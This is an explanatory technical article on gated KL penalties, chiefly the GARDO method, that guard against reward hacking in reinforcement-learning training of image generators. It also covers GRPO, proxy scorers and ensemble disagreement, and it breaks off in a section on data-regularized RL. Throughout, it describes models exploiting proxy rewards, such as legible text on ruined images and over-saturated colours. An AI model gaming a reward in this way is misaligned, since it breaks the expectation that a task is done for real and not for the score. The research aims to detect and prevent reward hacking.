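# Gated KL penalties and reward-model disagreement as a guard against reward hacking

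## Reward models, reward hacking and the KL penalty

A gated KL penalty is a safeguard used in training models that generate images, text or video. Developers often finish training such a model by having it generate samples, scoring them automatically and adjusting the model to make high-scoring samples more likely. The score captures only part of what people want, so a model trained on it for long enough can score highly with poor output, a failure called reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point. It limits reward hacking but slows learning. A gated penalty applies only to samples whose scores look untrustworthy. The leading example is *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a method for image generators.

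### How an image generator learns from scores

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of small steps, guided by a text prompt. Developers first train them on large collections of images, which gives them broad competence but leaves obvious gaps. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that much of this research starts from, renders requested text with only 59% accuracy, according to *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to close such gaps. The model produces outputs, receives rewards for them, and shifts towards those that earned more. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as standard practice for large language models but newer in image generation.

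To apply RL to image generation, researchers treat noise removal as a sequence of decisions. The model is the policy, the rule that picks actions. At each step it receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is to produce a slightly cleaner image. Only the finished picture receives a reward. In flow models, the starting noise determines the whole path to the picture, which leaves nothing to explore. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding fresh noise at every step in a way that preserves the model's overall distribution of images. They also cut the number of noise-removal steps from 40 to 10 during training. The pictures are rougher, but training runs more than four times faster and reaches the same reward, because it only requires distinguishing better pictures from worse ones.

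That algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ images (Liu and colleagues use 24), and a scorer gives each image $x^i$ a reward $R(x^i)$. GRPO then converts rewards into advantages, which measure how far each image stands above or below its own group:

$$A^i = \frac{R(x^i) - \text{mean}(R(x^1),\dots,R(x^G))}{\text{std}(R(x^1),\dots,R(x^G))}$$

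A positive advantage makes the steps that led to that image more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from changing those probabilities. The loop then repeats with new images, in the order given in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026): sample noise, generate, score, compute advantages, update. The same loop is used to train language models, with written answers in place of images. GRPO was first developed for language models, in the DeepSeekMath paper, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

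Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small lead as much weight as a large one. If four images score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the best one gets an advantage of 1.34. If they score 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the best one gets 1.41, a slightly stronger push for beating the group average by only 0.01. He and colleagues observe that image scorers often give near-identical scores to similar images, so the division can inflate meaningless differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that without the division, however, the model learns less from prompts where nearly every attempt failed and a few succeeded, which may be the most informative ones.

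### What the scores measure

The true reward is the quality people want. No one can measure it directly during training, so the model trains on a proxy reward. For images, proxies come in two broad kinds.

Rule-based scorers check one property by a fixed procedure. For rendered text, optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the image, and the reward is $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that should read "GARDO" but has one wrong letter scores 0.8, whatever the rest of the image looks like. GenEval, a benchmark for object composition, runs an object detector over the image and checks counts, colours and positions. Liu and colleagues use it as a reward that gives 0.75 to an image with three giraffes when the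 prompt specified four.

Such rules are narrow by design, and they also make mistakes within their scope. *GenEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that its verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. That is respectable, but it was measured on images from the generators of the day. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a newer method for composing objects, had the language model GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of its images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them satisfied the prompt. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) no longer uses GenEval as a main test, citing a substantial gap between GenEval scores and human preferences.

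The other kind of scorer is a neural network trained on human judgements. ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series learned from comparisons in which people chose between images made from the same prompt. The Aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP (a general-purpose model of images and text), learned from people's ratings of how good images look. It takes only the image as input, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so a beautiful picture can score very well even if it doesn't match the prompt.

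In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested how often each of these scorers picks the image people picked. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Human judgements behind it | Accuracy on the older test set (HPDv2) | Accuracy on the newer test set (HPDv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | ratings of images alone | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 137,000 comparisons | 74.0% | 58.6% |
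| PickScore | 584,000 comparisons | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 comparisons | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The test sets named after HPSv2 and HPSv3 favor those models, so the ranking should be read with some caution. The drop in accuracy from one column to the next is more informative. According to Ma and colleagues, the earlier preference models were trained mainly on images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, while the newer test set adds later generators and high-quality photographs. On these unfamiliar images, Aesthetic and ImageReward do only slightly better than chance. RL can create the same problem for a scorer, because it keeps changing the images the scorer judges.

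### When the score goes up and the pictures get worse

The formal definition of reward hacking that He and colleagues use comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model (usually the model as it stood before RL) and $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under $R$. The proxy is hackable if

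$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R).$$

In words, some policy that maximizes the proxy reward is worse, by the true reward, than the model was before training. A policy that improves on the starting model, but by less than its proxy score suggests, does not count as reward hacking under this definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues require that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of the starting policy, a condition missing from the GARDO version. Without it, a score that rewarded ugliness would count as "hackable", even though it was never a proxy for quality. Their example is a traffic simulator in which average speed stands in for short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary human driving, but a policy that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while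 the cars on the ramps never finish their commutes. Average speed was a reasonable proxy until the policy reached situations that human drivers almost never produce.

He et al. show reward hacking in image generation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the OCR reward with no KL penalty, and its text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 after 600 steps. When asked for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it, a model trained this way produces legible lettering, but the image is noisy, with a blurred background and visual artefacts. The HPSv3 score, which was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and the Aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.67. These scores are also proxies, so they can't prove that the true reward fell, but they are consistent with the visible flaws in the images.

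The symptoms depend on the reward. Hong and colleagues trained a different generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards separately. HPS led to garish, over-saturated colours. A reward from an object detector led to plain, uninteresting scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which made the objects easy to detect. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared under every reward they tried. Liu and colleagues found a subtler problem with PickScore. Without a KL penalty, image quality held up, but the outputs converged on a single style, and different random starts gave nearly the same picture.

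### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ over the policy's samples. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy produces more images that the reference model would rarely make. Calculating it for flow models takes little compute. With the noise that Liu and colleagues add, each step is a Gaussian distribution, and the divergence at that step is a scaled squared difference between the two models' predictions.

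Training with the penalty maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\tilde R(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. In the ordinary version, uniform KL, every sample pays at the same rate. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suggests why this should help. The proxy earned its trust on the kind of output that the starting model produces, so a policy that stays near that model stays where the score still means something.

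The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, no shift of probability from one image to another can raise the total, which requires $\tilde R(x) - \beta \log(p^*(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ to be the same for every image. Rearranging gives

$$p^*(x) \propto e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by a constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the reference model with each image's probability scaled up or down according to its proxy reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same result for a general set of actions and draws out a corollary: whatever the reference model can produce, the optimal policy can still produce with some non-zero probability. A KL penalty makes an output more or less expensive and never forbids it.

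$Z$ is impossible to compute in practice, but it cancels when one compares two images. Call the first $a$ and the second $b$, and write $\Delta$ for the proxy reward of $a$ minus that of $b$. Then

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = e^{\Delta/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to make either of two images, and the first scores 0.1 higher on the proxy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1, and the optimal policy makes the first image about 2.7 times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value that Liu and colleagues use for the OCR and GenEval rewards, the exponent is 2.5 and the ratio is about 12. With $\beta = 0.01$, their value for PickScore, the ratio is about 22,000.

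If the first image really is better, training should make the policy prefer it. If the extra 0.1 is spurious, say because the letters are crisp but the rest of the image is poorly rendered, the policy will prefer the worse image by the same factor. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which a real run may not reach. GRPO also divides rewards by the spread of scores in each group, which changes the effective strength of a given $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ still lets the policy move faster toward both real and illusory improvements, and a larger $\beta$ slows both, which is why a gate that could distinguish them would be useful.

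### Two reasons to doubt a score

Telling them apart without access to the true reward requires some sign that a particular score is unreliable. An ensemble, a set of models that all score the same sample, can provide one. RL researchers have long trained several copies of a value estimator (a network that predicts future reward) on different resamplings of the same data and used the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. The copies give similar estimates where data are plentiful, but diverge where data run out because each extrapolates differently. He and colleagues apply this idea to image scorers and interpret strong disagreement as a sign that an image lies outside the range where the scorers are reliable.

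This uncertainty comes from a lack of data and is called epistemic. More human judgements on images of the unfamiliar kind would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because people themselves disagree, and more judgements of the same kind will not remove it. Image preferences have a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. Ma and colleagues report average agreement among annotators of 59.9% in HPDv2 and 76.5% in their own dataset, for which annotators first had to pass a test. Their HPSv3 scorer accounts for the disagreement by predicting a bell curve for each image, with a mean and a width, instead of a single number. This raised accuracy modestly, from 70.6% to 72.8% on PickScore's test set and from 76.3% to 76.9% on their own.

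A guard against reward hacking should respond differently to images that annotators disagree about and images unlike those the reward model was trained on. Annotators may be evenly divided over a moody, underexposed photograph. A reward model trained on thousands of similar photographs can correctly give it a middling score with high uncertainty, and that uncertainty is no reason for restraint. The same annotators might all agree about a blurred storefront with perfect lettering, but the reward model's score could be unreliable because its training data included nothing similar.

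## The case for penalising only suspect samples

A uniform KL penalty penalises every image for drift, including images whose scores are sound. He and colleagues argue that most of this penalty is unnecessary. By the ratio formula, the optimal policy amplifies any lead in proxy reward, real or spurious. A penalty is useful only where the proxy ranks two images in the wrong order, because there is no hacking to prevent when people would rank them the same way.

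### When the proxy has the order right

The point about pairs extends to averages. For the optimal policy $p^*$, the change in average true reward relative to the reference model is

$$J(p^*, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) = \frac{\text{Cov}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(R(x),\, e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}\big]}.$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the proxy ranks all images as the true reward does, the exponential never falls when $R$ rises, so the covariance cannot be negative for any $\beta$. The policy could then train with almost no penalty and still not end up worse than it started. This holds even if the proxy greatly exaggerates the gaps between images, as long as it never reverses their order.

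A proxy can also misorder some pairs and still give a net improvement, provided the correctly ordered pairs carry more total weight. The weights depend on $\beta$. When the penalty is weak, the result depends almost entirely on whether the few top-scoring images are scored correctly.

### What the penalty costs

Penalising sound samples keeps the policy tied to the reference model's own preferences, which are the other factor in the ratio formula. He and colleagues point out that if two images earn the same proxy reward, the optimal policy still favours whichever one the reference model generated more often.

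Counting illustrates the size of the effect. When a prompt asks for ten objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws the right number about 1% of the time. Suppose that its failures all contain nine objects, and that the reward is 1 for ten objects and 0.9 for nine. With $\beta = 0.04$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct image by about 12, which raises the success rate to 11%. More training will not raise it further. The score in this example is correct, and the ceiling exists because the reference model rarely draws ten objects when asked. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 would raise the ceiling above 99%, but the penalty would then do just as little to restrain a spurious reward advantage of 0.1.

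He and colleagues add a complaint about timing. As the policy improves, it moves away from a fixed reference, so the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward part of the loss and the updates shrink. GARDO deals with this partly by resetting the reference model to the current policy from time to time, a component separate from the gate. (The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this reset as a moving average, but in GARDO's algorithm the replacement is complete and happens in one step.)

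This argument shows where restraint is unnecessary. It does not show that a KL penalty fixes the misranked cases, and it relies on someone being able to find them. It also concerns pairs, while a gate has to act on single images. The proxy can misrank a pair by overrating one image or underrating the other. He and colleagues target the overrated images, and the covariance formula supports that choice because those images dominate when the penalty is weak.

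### Which samples deserve restraint?

Several other groups have objected to penalising all samples equally, but they disagree about what should determine the penalty's strength. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, use the advantage. Their method, ADRPO, replaces the fixed coefficient with $\beta_0 - A$, where $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $A$ is the sample's advantage. With $\beta_0 = 1$, an image with an advantage of 0.8 gets a coefficient of 0.2, and one with an advantage of −0.8 gets 1.8, so the model can move further from the original on good samples than on poor ones. Fan and colleagues report that, with this method, a 2-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 beat models with 4.8 and 12 billion parameters on tasks such as matching colours to the right objects.

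ADRPO's rule is unsuited to preventing reward hacking, though. An image of a storefront with perfect lettering and a ruined background has a high OCR score and therefore a high advantage, so ADRPO would weaken the KL penalty on an image that GARDO is designed to penalise. Using the advantage to set the penalty makes sense only if the reward score is reliable.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trains language models on addition and weights the KL penalty at each step by the pre-trained model's certainty. The model being trained stays close to the pre-trained model where the latter was confident, and explores more freely elsewhere. This beat the standard penalty on the addition tasks, although the paper acknowledges that it does not help when the pre-trained model is confidently wrong. The method is meant to improve exploration and does not check whether the reward is reliable.

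Closest to GARDO in spirit are Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They work on language models and focus on the sign of the advantage: if a reward model's error flips it, training reinforces a bad answer. Some signs are much easier to flip than others, so Ono and colleagues measure how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip each one. That distance is

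$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert},$$

where $h_j$ is the reward model's internal description of answer $j$ and $\bar h$ is the average description in the group. An answer that barely beats the average while looking very unlike the rest has a fragile sign. The method needs only one reward model. Its remedy differs from GARDO's, because it shrinks the update from a fragile answer and leaves the KL penalty alone.

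### Disagreement in offline reinforcement learning

GARDO's own signal, disagreement among several models, comes from offline RL, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. A typical agent learns a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For actions that the records barely cover, the estimate is poor and tends to be too high. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore favour actions whose value is overestimated.

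Some remedies keep the agent close to the policy that produced the records, much as uniform KL keeps a generator close to its reference model. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that such an agent inherits the recorded policy's weaknesses. They also criticise a popular alternative, lowering the value of all unfamiliar actions equally. Both approaches tend to avoid actions slightly outside the records, even though these may be safe to evaluate.

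Their method measures uncertainty as the standard deviation across an ensemble of $K$ value functions:

$$U(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q^k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average estimate. During training, it subtracts a multiple of $U$ from the value of each action. An action near the data loses little and a remote one loses a lot.

Bai and colleagues checked that the spread behaves this way on a simulated walking robot. The value functions agreed most closely on the recorded actions. Adding a little noise to those actions increased the disagreement slightly, while a lot of noise or random actions increased it sharply. Across 15 simulated movement tasks, their method averaged 74.4 points, compared with 67.6 for the best rival, which kept the agent close to the recorded policy. The advantage was strong when the records came from mediocre policies, as one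 would expect if staying close to a weak policy holds the rivals back.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, had earlier used disagreement as a hard cutoff. They train four small networks to predict what happens after each action, and they class a combination of situation and action as unknown if the largest gap between any two predictions exceeds a threshold. In the simulation used for training, an unknown action leads to a dead end with a large negative reward. Kidambi and colleagues note that the predictions may still be accurate in an "unknown" region, but the data don't guarantee it.

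*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this hard division with MOPO, a similar method whose penalties rise gradually with uncertainty. GARDO also uses a hard division, in which an image either receives the KL penalty or does not. The earlier methods all make the agent pessimistic by lowering the value or reward of an uncertain action. GARDO instead leaves the reward of a suspect image unchanged and ties the policy more closely to the reference model.

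### Why GARDO borrows its ensemble

Applying the idea directly would mean training $K$ value functions for the image generator. Each would predict the finished picture's reward from a half-finished, noisy version, and the spread of the predictions would be the uncertainty. He and colleagues reject this as requiring too much computation, given the enormous range of possible noisy pictures and the complexity of the generation process.

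The two systems differ greatly in scale. Bai and colleagues' system, including its ten value functions, has 1.52 million parameters and completes 1,000 training steps in 52 seconds on one graphics processor. One GARDO training step, including generating the images, takes about 49 seconds on eight processors. Flux.1-dev, one of the generators that He and colleagues train, has 12 billion parameters.

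GARDO uses two light, ready-made reward models, the Aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and describes the added overhead as negligible. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced the second model, also proposed training generators directly against it, whereas GARDO uses it only to check another score.

The substitution saves computation, but it also changes what disagreement measures. Ten value functions trained on the OCR reward would all learn to predict full marks for a legible storefront, however bad the rest of the picture, because OCR software does score it highly. Disagreement among them could reveal uncertainty about the proxy's score, but not a gap between that score and what people want. Finding that gap requires scorers trained on something else, such as the Aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, which learned from human judgements. However, these scorers can also disagree with the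 proxy for reasons unrelated to reliability.

### How the gate works

GRPO generates 24 images per prompt and computes the advantages as usual. Aesthetic and ImageReward then score the same images. The three sets of numbers are not comparable, because a difference of 0.3 means something different on each scale.

GARDO therefore converts every score to a win rate, the share of the batch that the image beats. For a batch of $B$ images with scores $y^1, \dots, y^B$,

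$$w(y^i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[y^i > y^j],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image never competes with itself, so the highest possible win rate in a batch of ten is 0.9. Win rates keep the order of the scores and throw away the distances. Stretching or shifting a scorer's scale changes nothing.

The uncertainty score is the proxy win rate minus the average auxiliary win rate:

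$$U(x^i) = w\big(\tilde R(x^i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat R_n(x^i)\big),$$

where $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_K$ are the auxiliary reward models and $K = 2$. A high value marks an image that does much better on the proxy than on the other scorers.

The gate then applies the KL penalty to the fraction $k$ of images with the highest $U$. Training starts with $k = 0.1$. The published algorithm sets the threshold separately for each prompt, so the penalty initially applies to two or three images in each group of 24. The coefficient is $\beta = 0.04$ for those images and zero for the rest. The average over the group is about 0.004, less than half of the 0.01 that He and colleagues used for a mild uniform penalty.

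Because the threshold is a percentile, the gate selects the most suspicious images in a group even if none of them is very suspicious, whereas MOReL's fixed threshold can pass everything or reject everything. GARDO widens or narrows its gate by adjusting $k$. At each training iteration, it compares the average $U$ with the averages from the previous 20 iterations. If the new average is lower than all of them, GARDO multiplies $k$ by 0.9. If it is higher than all of them, GARDO multiplies $k$ by 1.1, so $k$ takes eight increases to double.

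In condensed form, and without GARDO's reference resets and its extra weight for varied images, the algorithm is:

```
k = 0.1, window = empty
for each training iteration:
    for each prompt:
        generate 24 images with the current policy
        A = advantages, from the proxy reward only
        U = proxy win rate - mean auxiliary win rate
        threshold = the (1 - k) percentile of U in this group
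        for each image:
            loss = RL loss based on A
            if U > threshold:
                loss = loss + beta * KL(policy, reference)
    update the policy
    u_mean = average U over all images in this iteration
    if window is full (20 values):
        if u_mean > max(window): k = min(1.1 * k, 1)
        if u_mean < min(window): k = 0.9 * k
    add u_mean to window, dropping the oldest value if full
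```

The auxiliary models are used only to calculate $U$. They are not part of the training reward, so the policy gets no credit for scoring well on them, and an image that both score low keeps its full advantage. Adding them to the reward would give the policy more models to exploit and would also dilute the task reward. When He and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% OCR, 10% Aesthetic and 10% ImageReward, with no KL penalty, the model took considerably longer to learn to render text.

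The rule for adjusting $k$ is less sensible than it looks, because without tied scores the average $U$ is always zero, however badly the policy is hacking the reward. When two images have different scores, exactly one of them wins the comparison, so every scorer produces the same total number of wins. This holds whether wins are counted within a prompt's group or across the whole batch. Neural scorers almost never give two images identical scores, but OCR and GenEval often do, and each tie gives the proxy one fewer win. If 12 of 24 images render the text perfectly and there are no other ties, the average $U$ is about −0.11.

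With a rule-based proxy, the average tends to fall as more images get the maximum score, which narrows the gate. With a neural proxy, the adjustment has nothing to respond to. As published, the adjustment tracks ties in the proxy's scores and is a poor measure of how much hacking occurs. This may not matter much in practice, because He and colleagues report that the share of penalised samples stayed at around 10%.

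### A batch of ten images

Suppose the prompt asks for a shop sign with 20 characters of text, and the policy generates ten images. The scores in the table are invented, and the win rates are in brackets.

| Image | OCR (proxy) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | $U$ | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 (0.9) | 4.3 (0.1) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.75 | yes |
| B | 0.95 (0.8) | 5.8 (0.9) | 1.2 (0.7) | 0.00 | no |
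| C | 0.90 (0.7) | 5.2 (0.5) | 1.0 (0.6) | 0.15 | no |
| D | 0.85 (0.6) | 5.5 (0.7) | 1.3 (0.8) | −0.15 | no |
| E | 0.80 (0.5) | 4.7 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.3) | 0.25 | no |
| F | 0.75 (0.4) | 5.3 (0.6) | 0.9 (0.5) | −0.15 | no |
| G | 0.70 (0.3) | 4.9 (0.3) | −0.2 (0.1) | 0.10 | no |
| H | 0.60 (0.2) | 5.0 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | −0.20 | no |
| I | 0.50 (0.1) | 5.6 (0.8) | 1.5 (0.9) | −0.75 | no |
| J | 0.30 (0.0) | 4.0 (0.0) | −0.9 (0.0) | 0.00 | no |

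Image A has flawless lettering on a noisy, blurred shopfront. It beats all nine others on OCR, but only one on Aesthetic and two on ImageReward, so $U = 0.9 - (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.75$. With $k = 0.1$ the gate selects one image in ten, which here is clearly A. A keeps its GRPO advantage of about 1.29, the largest in the batch, so training still pushes the policy towards similar images, but the KL penalty now opposes that push.

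Image B is an attractive photograph with one wrong letter. All three scorers rank it highly, and $U = 0.8 - (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0$. The policy can therefore move towards images like B without any penalty, even if the reference model rarely produced them. A uniform penalty would have discouraged that move.

Image I is another attractive photograph, but half the letters are wrong. Its score is $U = 0.1 - (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = -0.75$. The scorers disagree as much about I as about A, with a standard deviation of 0.36 across the three win rates for each image, so an ensemble method that measured spread would treat the two alike. GARDO ranks A first and I last, too low to be penalised at any realistic value of $k$.

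That asymmetry suits a guard against reward hacking, because a policy hacks a reward by producing images that score too well. Image I scores badly, with an advantage of about −1.14, so training will make such images rarer. This may be a loss if people would have liked the picture, but it is not an exploit that training would reinforce.

$U$, which He and colleagues call an uncertainty, measures only whether the proxy overrates an image relative to the auxiliaries. It can be zero even when the scorers contradict one another. An image with a proxy win rate of 0.5 and auxiliary win rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would get $U = 0$, because the auxiliary win rates average 0.5. Whether an image is penalised also depends on the rest of the batch. If A were missing, E would have the highest $U$ and would be penalised instead, although the evidence against E is much weaker.

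On the text-rendering task, the full GARDO method reached an accuracy of 0.92 after 600 steps, compared with 0.93 for training without a penalty and 0.86 with a mild uniform penalty. Its HPSv3 quality score was 9.75, about the same as before training. The main limitation He and colleagues acknowledge is that the method depends on auxiliary reward models. Two small scorers add little computation to training an image generator, but video generators already need far more, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method can scale to them.

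## The case for restraining every sample

A gate protects only against flaws its scorers can detect. A penalty on every sample needs no detector, so it also limits the damage from errors nobody has thought to look for. He et al. correctly object that most of this restraint is wasted, but avoiding the waste requires knowing which scores are sound.

### Protection against unknown errors

A standard result in probability, Pinsker's inequality, makes the argument precise. If the true reward $R$ lies between 0 and 1, then

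$$\big|J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The only property of $R$ that affects this limit is its range. If the divergence is 0.02, the average true reward can fall by at most 0.1, whether the fault is duplicated limbs, garish colours or something no scorer measures. A gated penalty gives no such limit, because the policy can move any distance on the images it does not penalise.

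However, the guarantee weakens as the model learns. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passes 50% of GenEval's counting prompts, and Liu and colleagues raised this to 95%. Any policy that makes that jump has a divergence of at least 0.5, which is enough for the bound to allow a fall of 0.5 in true reward. Going from 1% to 95%, as in the earlier example of drawing ten objects, takes a divergence of at least 4.2, which makes the bound useless. A small divergence doesn't guarantee any improvement either, particularly if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (usually small but occasionally enormous).

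In practice, uniform KL has done better than the bound guarantees. Liu and colleagues trained models on three rewards, with and without uniform KL, then tested them on general prompts. DeQA, one of their quality measures, responds to defects such as blur and distortion.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
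| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| OCR | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| OCR | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With GenEval and OCR, the penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the final score. The PickScore rows are a stronger argument against penalizing only suspicious samples. The models trained with and without the penalty look nearly the same on these measures, but the outputs of the one trained without it converged on a single style. Each image was fine on its own, so a gate that judges images one at a time would not have detected the problem. GARDO handles it separately from the gate, by giving extra weight to varied images.

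### Slower learning and a poor anchor

Uniform KL is usually criticised for being slow, and Liu and colleagues confirm that the penalty slows early training and that matching the unpenalised score takes longer. Their learning curves also show that the penalised model eventually reaches the same high reward with its image quality intact, which developers could not achieve by stopping an unpenalised run early. Some reward hacking still occurs on certain prompts.

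The KL penalty doesn't always slow training. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies the same kind of training to discrete flow models, which build images from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Training followed a similar course with $\beta = 0.01$ and with no penalty, reaching 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps in both cases. The penalty also improved most of the other rewards. That $\beta$ is a quarter of the value Liu and colleagues use for GenEval, so the result may only show that a light penalty slows training little.

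A more basic problem is that the reference model may be a bad model to stay close to. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) accept that some restraint is necessary and examine the weaknesses of its common forms.

Jena and colleagues prove that restraint is necessary. Suppose a policy sometimes produces an image that scores 0.8 when another image would score 0.9. Shifting probability from the first to the second raises the average reward, and further shifts like this keep raising it until all the probability is on the best-scoring image. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, using "reward hacking" to mean loss of diversity. The collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, which nobody could hack in the sense defined earlier. It would also happen with an average of several reward models,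 since that is just another reward.

The proof assumes that few images share the top score. PickScore fits that assumption, but OCR does not, because every image with flawless lettering scores 1 and the policy can divide its probability among those images in any way. With a gated KL penalty, the proof suggests that a policy trained on a neural scorer will tend to collapse onto the highest-scoring unflagged images.

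Jena and colleagues measured the limits of the KL penalty by training two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, on PickScore and HPSv2. They used DRaFT, which sends the reward's gradient directly back through the generator instead of using RL. They tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50, each requiring 32 GPU-hours. SDXL looked best at 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and looked best at 0.1, so a setting that works for one model may fail on another.

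They also tested LoRA scaling. LoRA trains a small set of add-on weights and leaves the original ones frozen. After training, the developer can shrink the add-on by a factor $\alpha'$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha'\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

Scaling down a model's LoRA weights needs no retraining. Jena and colleagues prove that, if the training loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum, the scaled-down model is the one that training with an added penalty on weight changes would have produced. LoRA scaling is therefore another uniform restraint, applied to weights instead of outputs. It balanced reward and diversity better than a KL penalty for models trained on PickScore, but worse for models trained on HPSv2.

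Jena and colleagues find two faults in both methods. The first is reference mismatch. If people prefer a style that the original model rarely produces, any pull towards that model works against the preference. Second, both methods restrain every noise-removal step equally. Protecting diversity mainly requires restraint in the early steps, because they determine which of many possible pictures will emerge, while late steps fill in the detail.

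Annealed importance guidance uses the original model for the first steps of generation and gradually shifts to the trained one. It achieved the best balance of reward and diversity in the paper's tests, though by a smaller margin on HPSv2. The 36 people in the user study compared it only with an unrestrained model, not with KL or LoRA scaling. The method did little to improve how well images matched their prompts, probably because the original model still determines the layout. This would make it poorly suited to training a generator to draw the number of objects a prompt specifies.

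### Anchoring to data instead of a model

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, keep the restraint broad but change where it is measured. The usual KL penalty is the reverse divergence, an average over the policy's own samples. The forward divergence averages over the reference's samples:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi(x)}\right].$$

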